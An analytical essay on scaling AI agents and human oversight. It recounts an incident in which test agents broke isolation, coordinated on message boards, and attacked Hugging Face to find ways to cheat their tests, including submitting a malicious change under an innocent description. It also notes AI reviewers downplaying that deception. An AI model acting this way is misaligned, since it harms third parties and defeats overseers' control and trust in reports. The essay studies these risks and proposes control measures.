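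People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold while output per developer doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 89 had a human review and 11 had none. By April 2026 there were 310 for every original 100, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 had none.

Code quality did not drop suddenly. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. AI review may have been a good replacement for human review, or the damage may take longer to appear.

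Reviewers didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. Human review declined across the whole company because there was too much to read.

The study covered a single company that put no limits on its developers' use of AI, and it measured the developers' output, not the number of agents they ran. It is good evidence that human review falls behind when AI increases the volume of work, but it can't show whether review would hold up differently with a thousand agents than with ten that each do a hundred times as much work.

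Open-source projects show a similar pattern with more exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

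For "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent even before such AI tools existed, so AI can explain at most part of the difference between them and everyone else. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that projects closed most pull requests from people working with AI without explicitly reviewing them.

Companies can reverse the move away from human approval if they choose. In a July 2026 survey, 75 per cent of firms with autonomous agents either let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the August figure at 56 per cent. The drop came just after news of a serious incident at OpenAI, but it may also reflect different people answering the two rounds of the trade survey.

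### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how to cheat on their tests.

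OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access in several parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours, and OpenAI took much longer than that to notice and stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
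| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service |
| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and halts the tests |
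| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

The alert that led OpenAI to act came eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI took another day to halt the tests and nine more days to stop the last known version.

Some people at OpenAI had noticed earlier. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June found that agents were leaving each other messages, and another team had seen similar activity in May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. More reviewers might not have helped, because staff had already found the activity and nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood it.

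The attack had mostly died down before OpenAI intervened. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### AI reviewers in the investigation

Both sides needed AI to understand what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts helped reveal the break-in, and that AI agents then analysed over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. At a minute per event, one person would have needed 35 working days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

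METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each record were only one million tokens long, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 34 working years to read them all. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

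The investigators found many errors in the agents' analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which people often could not check properly because the writing was too hard to follow.

METR's investigating agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, so the model was partly investigating copies of itself. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. The agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to check the first, suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but the second had the same weakness as the first, so adding it made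 the assessment worse.

Still, without AI review METR could not have investigated the incident in the time it had. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company made this estimate in hindsight, and the alert of 27 June shows that an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it.

### What one incident can show about numbers

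The incident shows that over a thousand agents can organise themselves despite measures to keep them apart, and can do serious damage before their operator understands what is happening. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether fewer agents would have done less damage.

Some evidence suggests that the number of agents mattered. Agents shared discoveries, so a password that one found became available to hundreds. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. METR believes the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with plenty of time. But it says it can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

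Other causes were also present. Most of the attackers ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

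Agents had also set up another message board five hours earlier, and OpenAI's models had been improvising such boards since May, so starting one didn't take a rare stroke of luck among tens of thousands of agents. A run with a few hundred of the same agents might have produced one too, but nobody ran that smaller test. Because the 700 agents influenced each other, they count as one observation rather than 700.

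### An experiment that could count against the claim

To test whether control weakens as agents multiply, researchers would have to change the number of agents and keep everything else the same. They could run groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model in a sealed environment, giving each agent the same tools, working time and type of task. The work could be harmless, like processing invoices for an imaginary company.

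The experiment is more informative if every group has one human reviewer per ten agents. If every group had ten reviewers instead, they would see a smaller share of what the largest group does and would miss more violations for that reason alone. If the reviewers of larger groups still miss more violations per agent when the ratio is fixed, the cause must be something other than a shortage of people, such as agents copying each other or reviewers failing to pass on what they know.

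Researchers could also test each group size with and without letting agents communicate. If control weakened only when agents could communicate, isolating them would be a better remedy than limiting their number.

To know how many violations people missed, researchers need to know how many there were. They could plant some by instructing certain agents to break harmless rules, such as approving an invoice without a signature. They would then measure three things:

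1. the share of planted violations that nobody detects;
2. the time from a violation to its detection;
3. the time from an order to stop until the last action by any agent.

They should also publish beforehand which results would count for and against the claim. The table gives example thresholds for groups with proportional review.

| Change from 100 to 10,000 agents | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
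|---|---|---|
| Share of violations undetected | Rises by more than 5 percentage points | Rises by less than 2 points |
| Median time to detection | More than doubles | Rises by less than a quarter |
| Time to a full stop | More than doubles | Rises by less than a quarter |

Results in between would be inconclusive. If reviewers miss about 10 per cent of violations, researchers would need around 1,700 planted violations at each group size to measure the change to within 2 percentage points. They would also need to repeat the experiment with many separate groups, because agents that influence each other can all go wrong together. If an hour of agent work cost a dollar, ten groups of 10,000 agents working for eight hours would cost $800,000, about twice the value of the credits that METR used.

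If control didn't weaken at all over a hundredfold increase in agents in such an experiment, anyone who predicted that it would weaken at larger numbers would have to explain at what number the weakening would begin. The experiment still would not settle what happens with 100 million agents.

A company that plans to give all its teams more agents could learn something similar from its ordinary work. It could choose at random which teams get them first, then compare how many mistakes slip through in each group before the remaining teams get theirs. The study by He and colleagues had to rely on developers who chose when to start using AI, which made it harder to tell which effects the AI caused.

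### Stop drills

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed said they could immediately halt an agent or cut off its access, while only 52 per cent said they monitor most or all of their agents live. The leaders were describing their own organisations, and EY sells advice on the subject. The 65 per cent figure also refers to stopping one agent, which is much easier than stopping all of them.

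If a stop command works on each agent with a probability of 99.99 per cent, independently of the others, there is a 99 per cent chance that it stops all of 100 agents. With 10,000 agents the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with 100 million, about 10,000 agents would keep running. At that scale, a complete stop is practically impossible without a way to find the agents it failed to stop.

A stop drill would measure how quickly a company can halt its agents. An outside observer would choose a group of agents and, without warning, order the company to halt them. The observer would time how long the last one took to stop, then look for copies that nobody had listed. Some drills should take place at weekends, since the break-in at Hugging Face did. The observer should also record which services failed while the agents were off.

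OpenAI's experience shows why the search for unlisted copies matters. On 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family, but six days later the company found another version still in use.

OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. Under its new rules, a severe alert summons staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test kept running because staff saw no need to stop it, and the new default would probably have led to a pause. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If each of 100 million agents caused a false alarm every 1,000 days, there would be 100,000 a day. At half an hour each, checking them would occupy 6,250 people full time.

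### Registers that let outsiders count agents

Hugging Face could count the attackers' actions but couldn't tell how many attackers there were. Its first report described thousands of actions from a "swarm" of temporary computing environments, and the company didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it. METR could estimate the number of agents only because OpenAI gave it internal records.

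A register of agents would make counting easier. Each entry could list the operator, the model, the agent's permissions, the hours it was active and a person who can stop it. The register would have to distinguish running agents from inactive ones. Each agent would show an identifier whenever it used an outside service, as a car shows a number plate.

Outsiders wouldn't have to take the register's total on trust. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. The same calculation works for agents that show identifiers on two websites:

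total number of agents ≈ agents seen on the first site × agents seen on the second ÷ agents seen on both

If one site saw 50,000 different agents in a week, another saw 40,000, and 2,000 appeared on both, there were about a million active agents. This estimate assumes that visits to the two sites are unrelated. It will be too low if agents that shop on one site tend to shop on the other, and much too high if operators give agents a new identifier for every job.

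Inspectors could also compare the identifiers they see with the register. If 4,000 of the 40,000 agents on the second site had identifiers that weren't in the register, about 10 per cent of the identified agents there would be unregistered. Repeating the check each month would show whether the register was keeping up with the growth in agents.

Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would be the hardest to count, because an agent that uses stolen passwords is unlikely to show a genuine identifier. But if identifiers became common enough, websites could block or restrict automated visitors without them. If an operator's agents misbehaved, the victim could then contact the operator the same day. Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week after the break-in to realize they were investigating the same agents.
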